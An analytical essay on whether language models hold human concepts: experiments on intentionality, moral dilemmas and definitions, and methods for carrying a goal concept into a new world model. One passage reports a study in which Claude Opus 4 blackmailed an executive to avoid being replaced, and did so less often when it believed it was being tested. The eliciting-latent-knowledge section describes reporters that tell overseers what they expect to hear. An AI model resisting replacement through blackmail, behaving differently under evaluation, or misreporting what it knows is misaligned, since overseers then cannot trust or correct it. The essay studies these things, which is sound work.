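In 2003 Joshua Knobe asked people about a company chairman who starts a profitable programme. The chairman has heard that it will also affect the environment, and says that he does not care. *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model* (2023) gives the results for Knobe's 78 participants. When the programme harmed the environment, 82 per cent said that the chairman harmed it intentionally. When it helped the environment, only 23 per cent said that he helped it intentionally. Philosophers call this result the Knobe effect. The stories differ only in whether the side effect is good or bad, so this is a variation of one feature in Carnap's sense.

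In *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025) looked for the same effect in small versions of three open models, Llama, Mistral and Gemma. They used 80 scenarios, half with harmful side effects and half with helpful ones. In one, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline, knowing that it will kill babies and not caring. The model rated from 0 to 10 how intentionally Bill caused the deaths. Each model rated every scenario 283 times, to match the number of people in an earlier survey. Those people's ratings were on average 3.15 points higher for harmful side effects than for helpful ones.

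Developers fine-tune chat models on examples of good answers and on human preferences. Before this step, the three models' intentionality ratings for harmful and helpful side effects largely overlapped. Afterwards, all three rated harmful side effects as more intentional than helpful ones, and this effect was strongest in Gemma.

To locate the change, Raimondi and colleagues gave the same scenario to both versions of a model. They copied the original version's activity at one layer into the same layer of the fine-tuned version, then let the fine-tuned version finish the computation. Replacing the activity at a single critical layer was enough to remove the effect. The critical layers were in the middle or later part of the networks.

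This is good evidence that fine-tuning produced the difference in ratings, but weaker evidence that one layer contains it. A layer's activity results from all the computation before it, so copying the original model's activity into a late layer of the fine-tuned model replaces the results of most of the fine-tuned model's computation. The flat ratings before fine-tuning are also ambiguous. The original models may not have tended to treat harmful side effects as intentional, or they may have done so but been bad at expressing it as a number, since nobody had yet trained them to follow instructions.

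Raimondi and colleagues call the effect a bias, but Knobe thought that moral considerations were part of how people's concept of intentional action works. By Chalmers' standard, the answer depends on whether people would keep their verdicts on ideal reflection. If they would, the chairman who harms the environment is in the primary intension of "acts intentionally", and a model "corrected" by patching no longer has the human concept. If they would not, the effect is a common human mistake that the models learned from human feedback. The ratings fit either account, so a designer who wants a system to punish only intentional harm still has to decide which to accept.

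### Causes and moral choices

Norms also affect people's judgments about causes. In another of Knobe's experiments, with Ben Fraser, a receptionist keeps pens on her desk that administrative assistants may take but professors may not. One morning a professor and an assistant each take a pen, and the receptionist has none left to write down an urgent message. Both acts were necessary for the problem, but people tend to say the professor caused it.

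In *MoCa* (2023), Allen Nie and colleagues collected stories about causes and moral choices from 24 cognitive science papers and labelled the factors in each story, such as whether someone broke a rule. Newer models' answers matched people's more often than older models' did. But the researchers also estimated how much each factor influenced the answers, and these estimates differed considerably between models and people. A model and a person can give the same answer in most cases for different reasons, and their answers may then differ in a case that combines the factors in a new way. All the models in the study are now several generations old.

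In 2025, Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder published a comparison of how several chat models and a representative sample of Americans responded to moral dilemmas. The models favoured inaction over action more strongly than people did. Most of the models were also biased towards answering "no", so their advice on the same dilemma could reverse when the question was phrased the other way round.

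Suppose a nurse is considering whether to report a colleague. A model answers no in 80 per cent of runs when asked whether she should report him, and no in 70 per cent when asked whether she should keep quiet. If these are her only two options, the figures for consistent answers would add up to 100 per cent. These add up to 150, which indicates a bias towards answering no. If the bias is the same size for both questions, it adds 25 points to each figure. The corrected figures are then 55 per cent against reporting and 45 per cent against keeping quiet, so the bias accounts for 25 of the 30 points by which the original 80 per cent exceeds an even split.

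A preference for inaction needs a separate test, because one can also describe inaction as something a person does. The tester can vary whether the worse outcome follows from an act or an omission, and ask each question in both directions. Cheung and colleagues compared models with and without fine-tuning and concluded that both biases probably came from training the models as chatbots. This seems plausible, since a company is more likely to get into trouble if its assistant recommends a harmful act than if it recommends doing nothing.

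### Stating a definition and applying it

Gettier's readers could judge cases without a correct definition of knowledge, whereas some language models can define a concept correctly and still fail to use it. When asked what an ABAB rhyme scheme is, GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme. It then failed to complete a poem in that scheme and, when asked, correctly judged that its own words did not rhyme.

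*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why this combination is misleading. Exams work for people because people misunderstand concepts in a few predictable ways. A student who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will make the same mistake in every haiku she writes, so an examiner can find it with one or two questions.

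Mancoridis and colleagues make this precise by treating an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that assigns 1 to each valid use or example and 0 to each invalid one. Let *f*\* be the correct interpretation. A small set of questions *S* is a keystone if every interpretation a human might have that matches *f*\* on *S* also matches it everywhere else. A model has potemkin understanding if it answers every question in a keystone correctly but its interpretation still differs from *f*\*. The name comes from the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

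They tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models' definitions were correct 94.2 per cent of the time. The researchers then counted mistakes in using the concepts that a model had defined correctly:

| Task | Average failure rate |
|---|---|
| Judging whether an example falls under the concept | About 27.5 per cent, where guessing would give 50 |
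| Producing an example that meets set conditions | 40 per cent |
| Editing something so that it does or does not fall under the concept | 40 per cent |

Mancoridis and colleagues report the first figure as 0.55 because they scale it so that guessing scores 1. They also tried a stricter keystone that required several correct classifications as well as the definition, but passing it predicted the remaining answers only slightly better than getting the definition right.

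The researchers did not give the same tasks to people, so it is hard to say how unusual these failures are. They argue from examples that people who understood the concepts would not make such mistakes. The argument is convincing for rhymes but less so for psychological biases, where behavioural scientists had to label posts from an internet forum. The models also date from 2024 and early 2025, so their exact failure rates should not be applied to current models. The gap between defining a concept and applying it is still a reason not to rely on definitions, since a system may state that a diamond is a crystal of carbon and still sort stones badly.

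The reverse dictionary task inverts Carnap's procedure by giving a model a description and asking for the word. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) applies this task to thousands of everyday object concepts and concludes that learning to predict text can by itself produce human-like conceptual representations. This is compatible with the failures Mancoridis and colleagues found, because a description that identifies one word usually describes a typical case, while applying a goal concept also requires judging untypical cases correctly.

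### Supplied definitions

Designers could try to avoid the problem by giving the model a definition each time. In *Conceptual engineering using large language models*, Allen does this for "planet" and "woman". His prompt names the concept, gives a definition of it, and names and briefly describes an entity. GPT-4 has to write an argument using only the definition, and then answer "positive" or "negative". Allen calls this a classification procedure, a term he takes from the philosopher Jennifer Nado.

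He ran the tests in October 2023, using three definitions of each concept. For each concept he drew 50 positive and 50 negative examples from Wikidata and took their descriptions from Wikipedia. The model's verdicts agreed closely with Wikidata, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.92 and 0.96 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

GPT-4 scored best on "planet" when given the definition that the International Astronomical Union adopted on 24 August 2006. Its verdicts differed from the database on only two of the 100 entities. But this definition requires a planet to orbit the Sun, and only eight bodies satisfy it, so at least 42 of the 50 positive examples must have failed it. GPT-4 accepted at least 48 of the 50, so at least 40 of the verdicts scored as correct contradicted the definition in the prompt. It may have read "the Sun" as "a star", or relied on information about planets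 from its training. Yet when it rejected a brown dwarf that the database listed as a planet, one reason it gave was that nothing in the description placed the object in orbit around the Sun.

Allen's high scores therefore show that GPT-4 agreed with Wikidata, but not that it followed the definition. *Can Large Language Models Follow Concept Annotation Guidelines?* (2023) separates the two influences. If *s* is a sentence to classify, *g* the supplied guidelines and *K* the prior knowledge, the correct label is the *c* that maximizes

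P(*c* | *K*, *g*, *s*).

When *K* and *g* support the same label, a tester cannot tell from the answer which of them the model used. The researchers therefore also supplied counterfactual definitions, which conflict with the usual ones. Only the larger models showed any ability to use these definitions, and that ability was limited. For example, a tester could supply a definition of "planet" that requires rings and check whether the model accepts Saturn and rejects Mars.

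In *Carnap's Robot Redux*, Allen presents his method as a way to build Carnap's robot. However, Carnap's robot received only a description and a word, because the investigator wanted to find out what the robot meant by the word. Allen's prompt also supplies a definition, which would have spoiled that experiment. Many recent prompts do the same. One in *What are They Thinking?* (2026), for instance, defines a concept and asks for a 1 if the input implies the concept and a 0 if it does not. Such prompts are useful for sorting text, but they test how well a model applies someone else's concept rather than whether it has a stable one of its own.

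Allen also prompts the model to answer "negative" when it lacks enough information to be sure. Carnap would have counted these cases separately, as part of the concept's zone of vagueness. A designer who read every "negative" as a "no" would think the concept had a sharp boundary where it may have none.

### What else could explain a verdict

If a model answers "yes" when asked whether a newly described stone is a diamond, its concept of diamond may include such stones. It may instead have recalled a similar published case, the wording may have favoured "yes", or its training may have made "yes" the more acceptable answer. The experiments above suggest how to distinguish these explanations.

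| Explanation | What to change | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Recall of a published case | A fact in a famous case that should reverse the verdict | The model still gives the famous verdict |
| Sensitivity to wording | The phrasing or the order of the answers, with the facts kept the same | The verdict changes |
| Training to give acceptable answers | The model, by testing versions from before and after fine-tuning | The verdict appears only after fine-tuning |
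| The boundary of the concept | One relevant fact at a time, in several unfamiliar stories and phrasings | The verdict changes with that fact and with nothing else |

Gettier's story of Smith can be altered to test whether a model is recalling a verdict. In the original, Smith has no idea where Brown is. Suppose instead that Smith has just had dinner with Brown in Barcelona, and therefore believes that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. Smith then knows this. A model that still denies that he knows it is probably repeating the standard verdict on a story it recognizes. Mancoridis and colleagues guarded against recall by using poems from competitions held after the models' training data ended. Allen did not. His prompts named each entity, and GPT-4 had probably read about many of them. He could have replaced the names with codes and removed any sentence that classified the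 entity.

Recall also matters when choosing test questions. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026), which studies whether models agree with their own answers, uses a prompt to select questions that require understanding a concept. The prompt excludes questions that test only factual recall or ask about opinions, historical events or particular people.

The easiest way to test a model's sensitivity to wording is to reverse the order of the answers. An early-2023 version of GPT gave the same answer in almost every run to some of the questions in *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, as if each had one correct answer. One of these answers, "A lot of praise", did not recur when the researchers reversed the options. Near-unanimity over repeated runs can therefore look like certainty when it depends on the order of the options. People are also sensitive to wording,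 as the surveys about Gödel showed, so a tester should compare the size of the effect in models with its size in people.

The test for training is the hardest to interpret. An effect that appears after fine-tuning may be a habit of giving safe answers, or fine-tuning may have taught the model where a concept's boundary lies. Children also learn concepts partly from correction, and we don't conclude that their concepts are fake. The tester can compare sensitive and neutral subjects to help decide between these explanations. If a model treats side effects as intentional when they kill babies but not when they ruin a batch of bricks, the response may come from training about violence. If it treats bad side effects as intentional whatever the subject, its concept of intention is a better explanation.

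None of these tests examines how the model reaches a verdict. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that language models do not produce text by judging, and that their answers may match ours without any of the operations that make a judgment answerable to the world. This is a good reason not to infer that a model thinks like a human because it answers like one. But if its verdicts track the relevant facts across hundreds of new cases and phrasings, designers can predict its next verdict fairly well, whether or not the model is judging.

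### From a verdict to an action

A model's correct verdict on a described case doesn't show what the model will do when it has a task. Chalmers points out that if the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active in a system, it may be representing an instruction to kill humans or one not to kill them. A questionnaire tests only how a system uses a concept to answer questions. A different internal feature may control its actions, as in the system that deferred to gemmologists but chose stones by their sparkle. Or the system's goal may be just to fill boxes cheaply.

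Mancoridis and colleagues measured something close to this gap on a small scale. They asked models to produce an example or a counterexample of a concept, such as two words that almost rhyme. In a separate query, they asked each model whether its own output was an example. Producing the output is a simple kind of action, and the second answer is a verdict on it. In about 32 per cent of cases, GPT-4o's verdict contradicted what it had been asked to produce. The figure was about 1.5 per cent for o3-mini, a smaller model that reasons before it answers. (The published scores, 0.64 and 0.03, are twice as high because they use the same scaling.) The gap therefore differs greatly between systems, and designers would have to measure it in their own.

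Models asked only to judge described cases had no reason to act against their verdicts. In *Agentic Misalignment*, which Anthropic researchers published in June 2025, models had a goal and access to a company's email, and faced a threat to their continued operation. In one simulated scenario, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an executive in 96 per cent of runs to avoid being replaced. Several models acknowledged in their written reasoning that blackmail was unethical, then sent the blackmail message anyway. The same models would presumably have classified blackmail as wrong on a questionnaire, so their concept of wrongdoing may have been ordinary even though it did not determine what they did.

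The researchers also asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test before it acted. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it said it was being tested. A model's written reasoning is an unreliable guide to what it represents, so this does not establish that the belief caused the difference. Still, Carnap's questions about unicorns and liquid iron are obviously test questions. If a system behaves differently when it recognizes a test, its answers may be least informative about the situations that worry its designers most.

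A direct comparison would present the same cases to a system in two forms. In a questionnaire, the system would read a description of a stone and classify it as a diamond or not. In a simulated warehouse, it would find the same facts in a stock record while filling an order for diamonds, without being asked to classify the stone. If it rejected 95 of 100 look-alikes in the questionnaire but shipped 30 of the same 100, at least 25 of the shipped stones would be ones it had rejected.

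The tester can then vary the price of the look-alikes. If the system ships them only when they are cheaper, it can probably tell the stones apart, and the fault lies in its goal. If price makes no difference, she can have it label each stone before packing. If the labels are correct and the mistakes disappear, the system had the concept but wasn't using it for the task. If the labels are correct but it still ships the look-alikes, a better concept of diamond would not help.

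## Translating a goal from one world model to another

Suppose a system has passed such tests, so it judges unfamiliar stones as its designers would and uses the same concept when it fills an order. If its theory of physics then changes, it has to apply the old concept in a new world model. Chalmers' account of primary intensions and Carnap's method of cases together suggest how it could do this, although nobody appears to have published the resulting procedure.

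### The procedure

Let *c* be the goal concept. The new world model contains several hypotheses *h*, each with a probability P(*h*), and the system can choose among several plans *a*.

1. Choose *c*, and specify whose concept it is and when they held it.
2. Choose a vocabulary that the holders of *c* understand and the new model can express. Leave out *c* and its near-synonyms.
3. For each hypothesis, describe the present world in this vocabulary, including the things from which people learned *c*.
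4. Describe each kind of thing that the plans would produce. Ask a judge who has the concept whether *c* applies to it if the whole description is true. The judge answers "yes", "no" or "undecided".
5. For each plan and hypothesis, count the units that get a "yes" (Y) and the units that get "undecided" (N). Set U(*a*, *h*) = Y + *g* × N, where *g* is the score for an undecided unit.
6. Choose the plan with the highest Σ P(*h*) × U(*a*, *h*).

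Step 3 fixes the reference of *c* before the system compares any plans, as suggested earlier for the diamond colony.

### Scoring the undecided cases

Suppose physicists discover that carbon nuclei come in two forms, left-handed and right-handed, which behave identically in every experiment the old model covered. Under hypothesis 1, with probability 0.7, mined diamonds contain both forms. Under hypothesis 2, with probability 0.3, they contain only left-handed nuclei.

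Plan A would make 10 tonnes of crystal from right-handed nuclei. The judge says this is diamond under hypothesis 1, because people already apply the word to stones with such nuclei. Under hypothesis 2 the judge is undecided, much as people might be about carbon-14. Plan B would make only 8 tonnes, but the crystal would have the same composition as mined stones, so it counts as diamond under both hypotheses.

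| Plan | Hypothesis 1 (0.7) | Hypothesis 2 (0.3) | Expected utility if *g* = 0 | Expected utility if *g* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 count | 10 undecided | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7 | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 5 = 8.5 |
| B | 8 count | 8 count | 8 | 8 |

The system chooses B if undecided units score nothing and A if they score half. The two plans are equally good when 7 + 3*g* = 8, so the choice changes at *g* = 1/3. The physics and the judge's verdicts are the same in both columns, and only the rule for gaps differs.

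The right value of *g* depends on why the judge is undecided. If the judge lacks information, *g* can be the probability that more information would lead to a "yes". If the concept leaves the question open, there is no correct answer to assign a probability to, and *g* expresses how much the designers want such crystals.

The system could also ask them. Suppose it thinks they are equally likely to accept or refuse the crystals. If they accept, it chooses A and makes 10 tonnes that count. If they refuse, A is worth only 7, so it chooses B, which is worth 8. By asking, it can expect 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 8 = 9 tonnes, compared with at most 8.5 if it doesn't ask, so asking is worth up to half a tonne of diamond.

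A generous score for undecided units also rewards the system for producing borderline cases. If some plan C could make 30 tonnes of a cheap material that is undecided under both hypotheses, it would score 15 at *g* = 0.5 and beat both A and B, so the system would fill its warehouse with that material. A score of zero removes this incentive, but it is cautious only for things the designers want more of. If the goal is to prevent harm, a score of zero would make the system ignore every undecided case, so the cautious choice is to count those cases in full.

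A score of zero is also a problem if the judge is undecided about everything under some hypothesis. The system then chooses based only on the other hypotheses, however improbable they are, as Yudkowsky's diamond agent did. Designers could have the system stop and consult them whenever the hypotheses under which the judge never answers "yes" have a total probability above, say, a tenth. The same rule would cover goals that turn out to have no object, as in Pärnpuu's example of a program that has to find the sister of a man who has none.

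### Which version of the concept to keep

If designers store only a definition of the goal, that definition may contain a mistake about the world. Yudkowsky's *Rescuing the utility function*, on Arbital, extends his warmth example to a person with such a definition. She starts out liking warm summers and warm water, then learns the theory that heat is a fluid called caloric and concludes that she values caloric. When physicists show that heat is the motion of particles, she could give up on warmth, look for whatever most resembles caloric (perhaps electricity), or return to her original liking for warmth and attach it to moving particles. Yudkowsky prefers the last option because her theory about caloric came from a factual mistake.

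Going back is not always necessary. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Alice believes in private property and then realizes that her body constantly exchanges atoms with air that nobody owns. Her belief never depended on mistaken physics, so she can keep it and say that she owns a changing collection of atoms. Yudkowsky leaves open how much of a person's explicit theories to keep. One argument against discarding too much is that people may have reached some of their best principles partly through factual errors. He suggests, for instance, that Christian beliefs about souls helped people conclude that slavery was wrong.

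The type-6 token resembles the theory about caloric, since it replaced people's understanding of diamonds with a theory of what diamonds were. Designers can guard against this by storing what came before the theory, such as samples of the stones people learned the word from and their judgments about a range of described cases.

Yudkowsky also suggests asking what a person would have valued if she had grown up knowing the truth about heat. The judge does something similar with a description of the new physics, but the answers can differ because the judge decides what the word "warmth" refers to, while Yudkowsky's question is about what the person should go on wanting.

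### Describing the new world in old terms

For diamonds, the judge and the new model can share terms that remain usable when physics changes, such as those for shape, position, mass, colour, laws and causes. Pärnpuu treats ontology identification as an umbrella term for problems that vary widely in difficulty, and the discovery that atoms have parts is one of the milder ones, in which the new model only adds detail. At the opposite extreme, two theories are incommensurable, and nobody can find counterparts in one for the terms of the other. If that happened even to words for shapes and colours, the system could not describe the new world to the judge and would have to stop.

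Goals that depend on social context need a richer vocabulary. Pärnpuu's example is a pointing finger, which is neutral in some cultures and very insulting in others. A system with the goal of not insulting anyone could describe every movement of the finger correctly, and the judge might still be unable to tell whether the gesture was an insult. An ideal reasoner could work out the local customs from PQTI, but a real judge needs to be told what they are.

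A full description would also be too long to read. A gram of diamond contains about 5 × 10²² atoms, and a judge reading ten atomic positions a second would need about 160 trillion years to finish the list. Any usable description is therefore a summary, and whoever writes it decides which facts matter. A tester can check a summary by adding further facts at random. If she adds 200 and none changes the verdict, she can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1.5 per cent of the facts she is drawing from would change it, since 0.985²⁰⁰ is about 0.05. But a single rare fact may still reverse the verdict, and random checks are unlikely to find it.

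The system will normally have to write the summary, because nobody else knows the new model well enough. It may then describe the world as the judge expects it to be. Paul Christiano and colleagues raised this problem in 2021 under the name "eliciting latent knowledge". In their main example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the cameras will show. Its owners want to know whether the diamond is still there, but the footage may not show this if a thief has tampered with the cameras. So they train a reporter, an extra part of the system that answers questions about the vault.

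Training could produce a reporter that is a direct translator, which gives the answer the model internally represents, or a human simulator, which gives the answer a person would infer from the footage. Suppose the owners train the reporter on 10,000 cases that they can check themselves. Both kinds of reporter would answer every case correctly, so the training data give no reason to prefer the direct translator. The two differ only in cases where people would be fooled. A preference for simple reporters may favor the human simulator, because a direct translator has to interpret a large and unfamiliar predictive model.

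In the carbon example, a human simulator would describe the nuclei as chemists had always described them, and the judge would approve plan A without learning that there was a decision to make. The shared vocabulary gives some protection, because people can weigh or scratch a stone to check what the system tells them. They have to rely on its honesty only for facts they cannot measure.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) reviews evidence that models often contain relevant knowledge before they express it reliably. In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues found that language models can estimate whether their own answers are correct, and Collin Burns and colleagues found, without using labelled answers, directions in models' internal activity that track truth. Such a direction could in principle track what most people believe instead, since common belief and truth usually coincide in human-written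 text.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* proposes varying the quality of the evaluator during training and telling the model how good each one is. In use, the model answers as if to an ideal evaluator. For diamonds, the evaluators might range from a hurried shop assistant to a gemmologist with a laboratory. The model could learn from the differences between them how answers change as evaluation improves. But if every evaluator believed that carbon nuclei had only one form, comparing their answers would not reveal the error.

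### A judge who makes mistakes

The judge could be a person, a group of people or a language model, and all of them make mistakes. An error rate that seems low on a questionnaire can be much more harmful when a planner searches through many options. Suppose a system considers 1,000 materials that are cheaper to make than diamond, and the judge wrongly accepts 5 per cent of them as diamond. A system designed to make as much "diamond" as possible will then choose one of those 50 or so materials instead of diamond, even though the judge classified the other 95 per cent correctly.

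Requiring three judges to agree would reduce the expected number of wrongly accepted materials to 1,000 × 0.05³ = 0.125, if their mistakes are independent. Three copies of one language model would not meet this condition, and neither would three people who learned about diamonds from the same textbook. Designers can also limit the search, for example by letting the system propose only ten materials. The system would then find fewer of the judge's mistakes, but it might miss better ways of making diamond.

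### De Blanc's maps between models

Another approach compares the two models without asking anyone what the goal word means. De Blanc developed this approach for models with finitely many hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the world moves to a new state, and the agent's sensors give a reading. The states may differ between the old model and the new one, but the possible actions and sensor readings must be the same.

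De Blanc looks for a map φ that assigns to each new state a probability distribution over old states, and for a second map ψ that does the reverse. (He writes the second as φ⁻¹, although it need not be a true inverse.) Let T₀ and T₁ be the matrices that describe how an action changes the state in the old and new models, and A₀ and A₁ the matrices that give the sensor readings. The maps should make these approximations as close as possible for every action:

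- T₁ ≈ ψT₀φ and T₀ ≈ φT₁ψ
- A₁ ≈ A₀φ and A₀ ≈ A₁ψ

By the first formula, the agent can translate a new state into the old model, predict an action's effect there, translate the result back, and get nearly the same prediction as the new model gives. De Blanc measures the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The utility of a new state is then the average utility of the old states that φ assigns to it.

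De Blanc's example is an agent in a corridor that it believes has four squares. The agent can step left or right, and its sensors detect only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc's program started from random maps and improved them in small steps. It sometimes got stuck on poor solutions, so he took the best of ten runs. The third column of the table gives the new utilities for the agent's goal, and the fourth gives them for a goal that de Blanc did not consider.

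| New square | Old square, according to φ | Utility if the goal was the right end | Utility if the goal was the third square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 | 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

For de Blanc's own goal, the translation gives the result anyone would want. The other goal, once translated, is for the agent to stand in the fourth square. That is correct if the designers meant "one step from the right end" and wrong if they meant "two steps from the left end". Both descriptions picked out the same square in the old corridor, so neither model contains the information needed to choose between them. A judge could choose if they knew why the designers wanted the agent in that square.

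The map also gives every new state a utility. Each new state's probabilities must add up to 1, so even a state with no real counterpart is matched to some old states and gets an average of their utilities. This is why the third square scores about half. In effect, de Blanc's method sets *g* at about 0.5 there, though no one chose that value.

De Blanc lists several cases that his method does not handle, including new sensors, time steps of different lengths and models with continuous states.

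### Natural latents

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when one agent can be sure that its concepts will translate into another's. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who assign the same probability to every combination of values of two observations, X₁ and X₂. Each agent explains these observations with a latent variable, a quantity it does not observe directly. Alice wants a guarantee that, whatever latent Bob uses, anyone who knows its value can work out the value of hers.

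Her latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: once Λ is known, X₁ and X₂ give no further information about each other, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
- Redundancy: each observation is enough to determine Λ, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

Suppose X₁ and X₂ each record the density, hardness and weight of a different chip from the same stone, and let Λ be the stone's material. Alice can identify the material from either chip's measurements, so Λ is redundant. Once she knows the material, the weight of one chip doesn't help her predict the weight of the other, so Λ also mediates.

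The main theorem assumes that both agents' latents mediate between the observations. Alice's guarantee then holds if and only if her latent is also redundant. Redundancy is enough because the two chips have the material in common, and any latent of Bob's that explains everything they have in common must contain that information. Redundancy is also necessary. If Alice's latent were the material and the weight of the first chip, it would still mediate, but Bob might use the material alone, and he could not recover the weight from it.

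Real cases usually meet the conditions only approximately, so Wentworth and Lorell prove versions of the theorem that allow for errors. In one example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and notes which side came up more often in each. The two results nearly always agree. Given the flips in one batch, the uncertainty about the other batch's result averages 0.058 bits, compared with 1 bit for the toss of a fair coin. By the theorem, someone who knows the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often.

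Temperature is another of their examples. In a gas at equilibrium, any moderately large portion reveals the temperature, and portions far enough apart are otherwise nearly independent. This helps de Blanc's agent that has to keep a region at a certain temperature. If the new physics makes the same predictions as the old physics about two portions of the gas and explains why they are related, the agent can recover the temperature from the new physics, even if it does not include atoms.

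The guarantee holds only if both agents agree in their predictions about the observations, although they may disagree about everything else. Wentworth and Lorell point out that natural latents do not always exist. For example, it is hard to think of two separate parts of a town that would each reveal whether the council had divided the water fairly. A network like the one that predicted orbits without a consistent law of gravity might also contain no variable that meets the mediation condition. The theorem shows only that a translation exists, but the agents still have to find out which words refer to which latents.

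### Translating between embedding spaces

Two trained networks may represent the same things with vectors that have nothing obvious in common. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to translate between text embeddings, which are vectors that represent whole passages of text, without any matched pairs. The researchers were concerned about security, because a thief who steals a database of vectors could use the method to find out what the documents were about. Designers might hope to use something similar to find the vector in a new system that corresponds to an old system's "diamond" vector.

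The method relies on well-trained networks arranging the same meanings in similar patterns. Jha and colleagues trained a network called vec2vec to translate both sets of vectors into a common space and out again. A vector translated into the other space and back should end up where it started, and vectors that were close together should stay close. A second network learns to distinguish translated vectors from real ones, while vec2vec learns to make them indistinguishable.

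The researchers trained vec2vec on text from user queries and Wikipedia answers, and the two models had no passage in common. They tested it on batches of 8,192 passages, counting a translation as a match if it was closer to the correct vector than to any other in the batch. Three of the five models in the main test were so similar that nearly every passage matched without translation. For the other pairs, vec2vec matched 82 to 100 per cent of the passages, whereas untranslated vectors matched almost none.

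The results were much worse for hospital patient records, which were unlike the training text. Similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated, but the average similarity can be misleading, as it is for one pair of models, GTR and E5.

| Translation from GTR to E5 | Average similarity to the correct vector | Correct matches | Average rank of the correct vector among 8,192 |
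|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and Wikipedia answers | 0.83 | 84% | 2.9 |
| Patient records | 0.82 | 1% | 1,414 |

The similarity hardly changed, so a designer who checked only that would have thought the translation still worked. The translated vectors were probably close to those for medical records in general without identifying the right record. A translated "diamond" vector could likewise point to gemstones without distinguishing diamond from zirconia.

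Training was also unstable, and Jha and colleagues kept the best of several attempts. *Mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) replaced the network with something close to a rotation. The method groups each model's vectors into clusters, then matches clusters between the models by comparing the similarities among clusters within each model. Suppose one model has clusters P, Q and R, with similarities of 0.8 between P and Q, 0.3 between P and R, and 0.1 between Q and R. If the other model's clusters have similarities of 0.1 between 1 and 2, 0.3 between 1 and 3, and 0.8 between 2 and 3, then P must correspond to 3, Q to 2 and R to 1. The method then finds the rotation that best fits these matches and refines it. Dar reports that it equals or outperforms vec2vec with 60,000 passages instead of 2 million, on an ordinary processor.

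Both methods start from models that people trained on similar material for the same purpose. A system that has discovered new physics may have clusters with no counterpart in the old system. A translation would also preserve the old system's faults, so if the old vector responded to sparkle rather than diamond, the new one would too.

The methods give different results for plan A's right-handed crystals when mined stones contain only left-handed nuclei. The last column is an inference from how each method works.

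| Method | What the two models must have in common | What the method produces | Are plan A's crystals diamonds under hypothesis 2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case judgments | A vocabulary for descriptions | "Yes", "no" or "undecided" | Undecided |
| De Blanc's maps | Actions and sensor readings | For each new state, the probabilities of old states | Yes, because the old sensors cannot distinguish the two forms |
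| Eliciting latent knowledge | Questions that people can answer in easy cases | Answers to further questions | It reveals the form of the nuclei but not whether they count |
| Wentworth and Lorell's natural latents | Predictions about two or more observations | The old variable as a function of the new one | Yes, because no old observation distinguishes the two forms |
| Jha and colleagues' translation | Similar texts and a similar training purpose | A vector in the new system | It depends on how people write about such crystals |

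De Blanc's maps and natural latents count the crystals because both define the old concept by what the old model could observe. The designers may want this, but neither method lets the system discover that there was a choice about whether to count them. A system could use natural latents to find likely counterparts of "diamond" and a judge to check them.

### Whether a machine could extend a concept by itself

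Alignment researchers disagree about whether a machine could do the whole translation from a limited set of examples. Suppose people label only the cases they can check, and a method uses those labels to find a reporter that answers "Is the diamond in the vault?" The method must be safe, meaning its reporter never answers "yes" when the true answer is "no". It must also be useful, meaning the reporter correctly answers "yes" in at least one case that people could not have checked.

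Critics argue that a method like this would be too powerful. Because its "yes" answers are always correct, its users can add the new case to the labelled examples and run the method again. A set of 1,000 examples grows to 1,001, and the next run adds at least one more. As long as the users can keep finding suitable predictive models, the process stops only when the reporter answers every case correctly, however strange.

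Applying a concept to strange cases seems to require knowledge of what people care about. In the critics' example, a surgical robot turns a pet dog into its mirror image, down to the molecules. Every organ works, but the dog can no longer digest any food on Earth and starves, so its owner would not call the operation a success. Yet moving or rotating the dog would have been harmless, and nobody would mind a mirror-image diamond. The critics conclude that a reporter would need information about people's values to determine which altered dogs still count as "healthy". They ask where that information could have come from, since the labelled examples covered only plain factual questions.

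They concede that they have not proved such a method impossible, and others have found gaps in the argument. If a reporter may answer "ambiguous", a planner can look for a plan under which the diamond is clearly safe. There may also be many cases, such as a diamond behind a tampered camera, where people cannot check the answer but the concept is clear. The argument also assumes that users can always find a suitable predictive model for the next, larger set of cases, which becomes less plausible as the cases get stranger.

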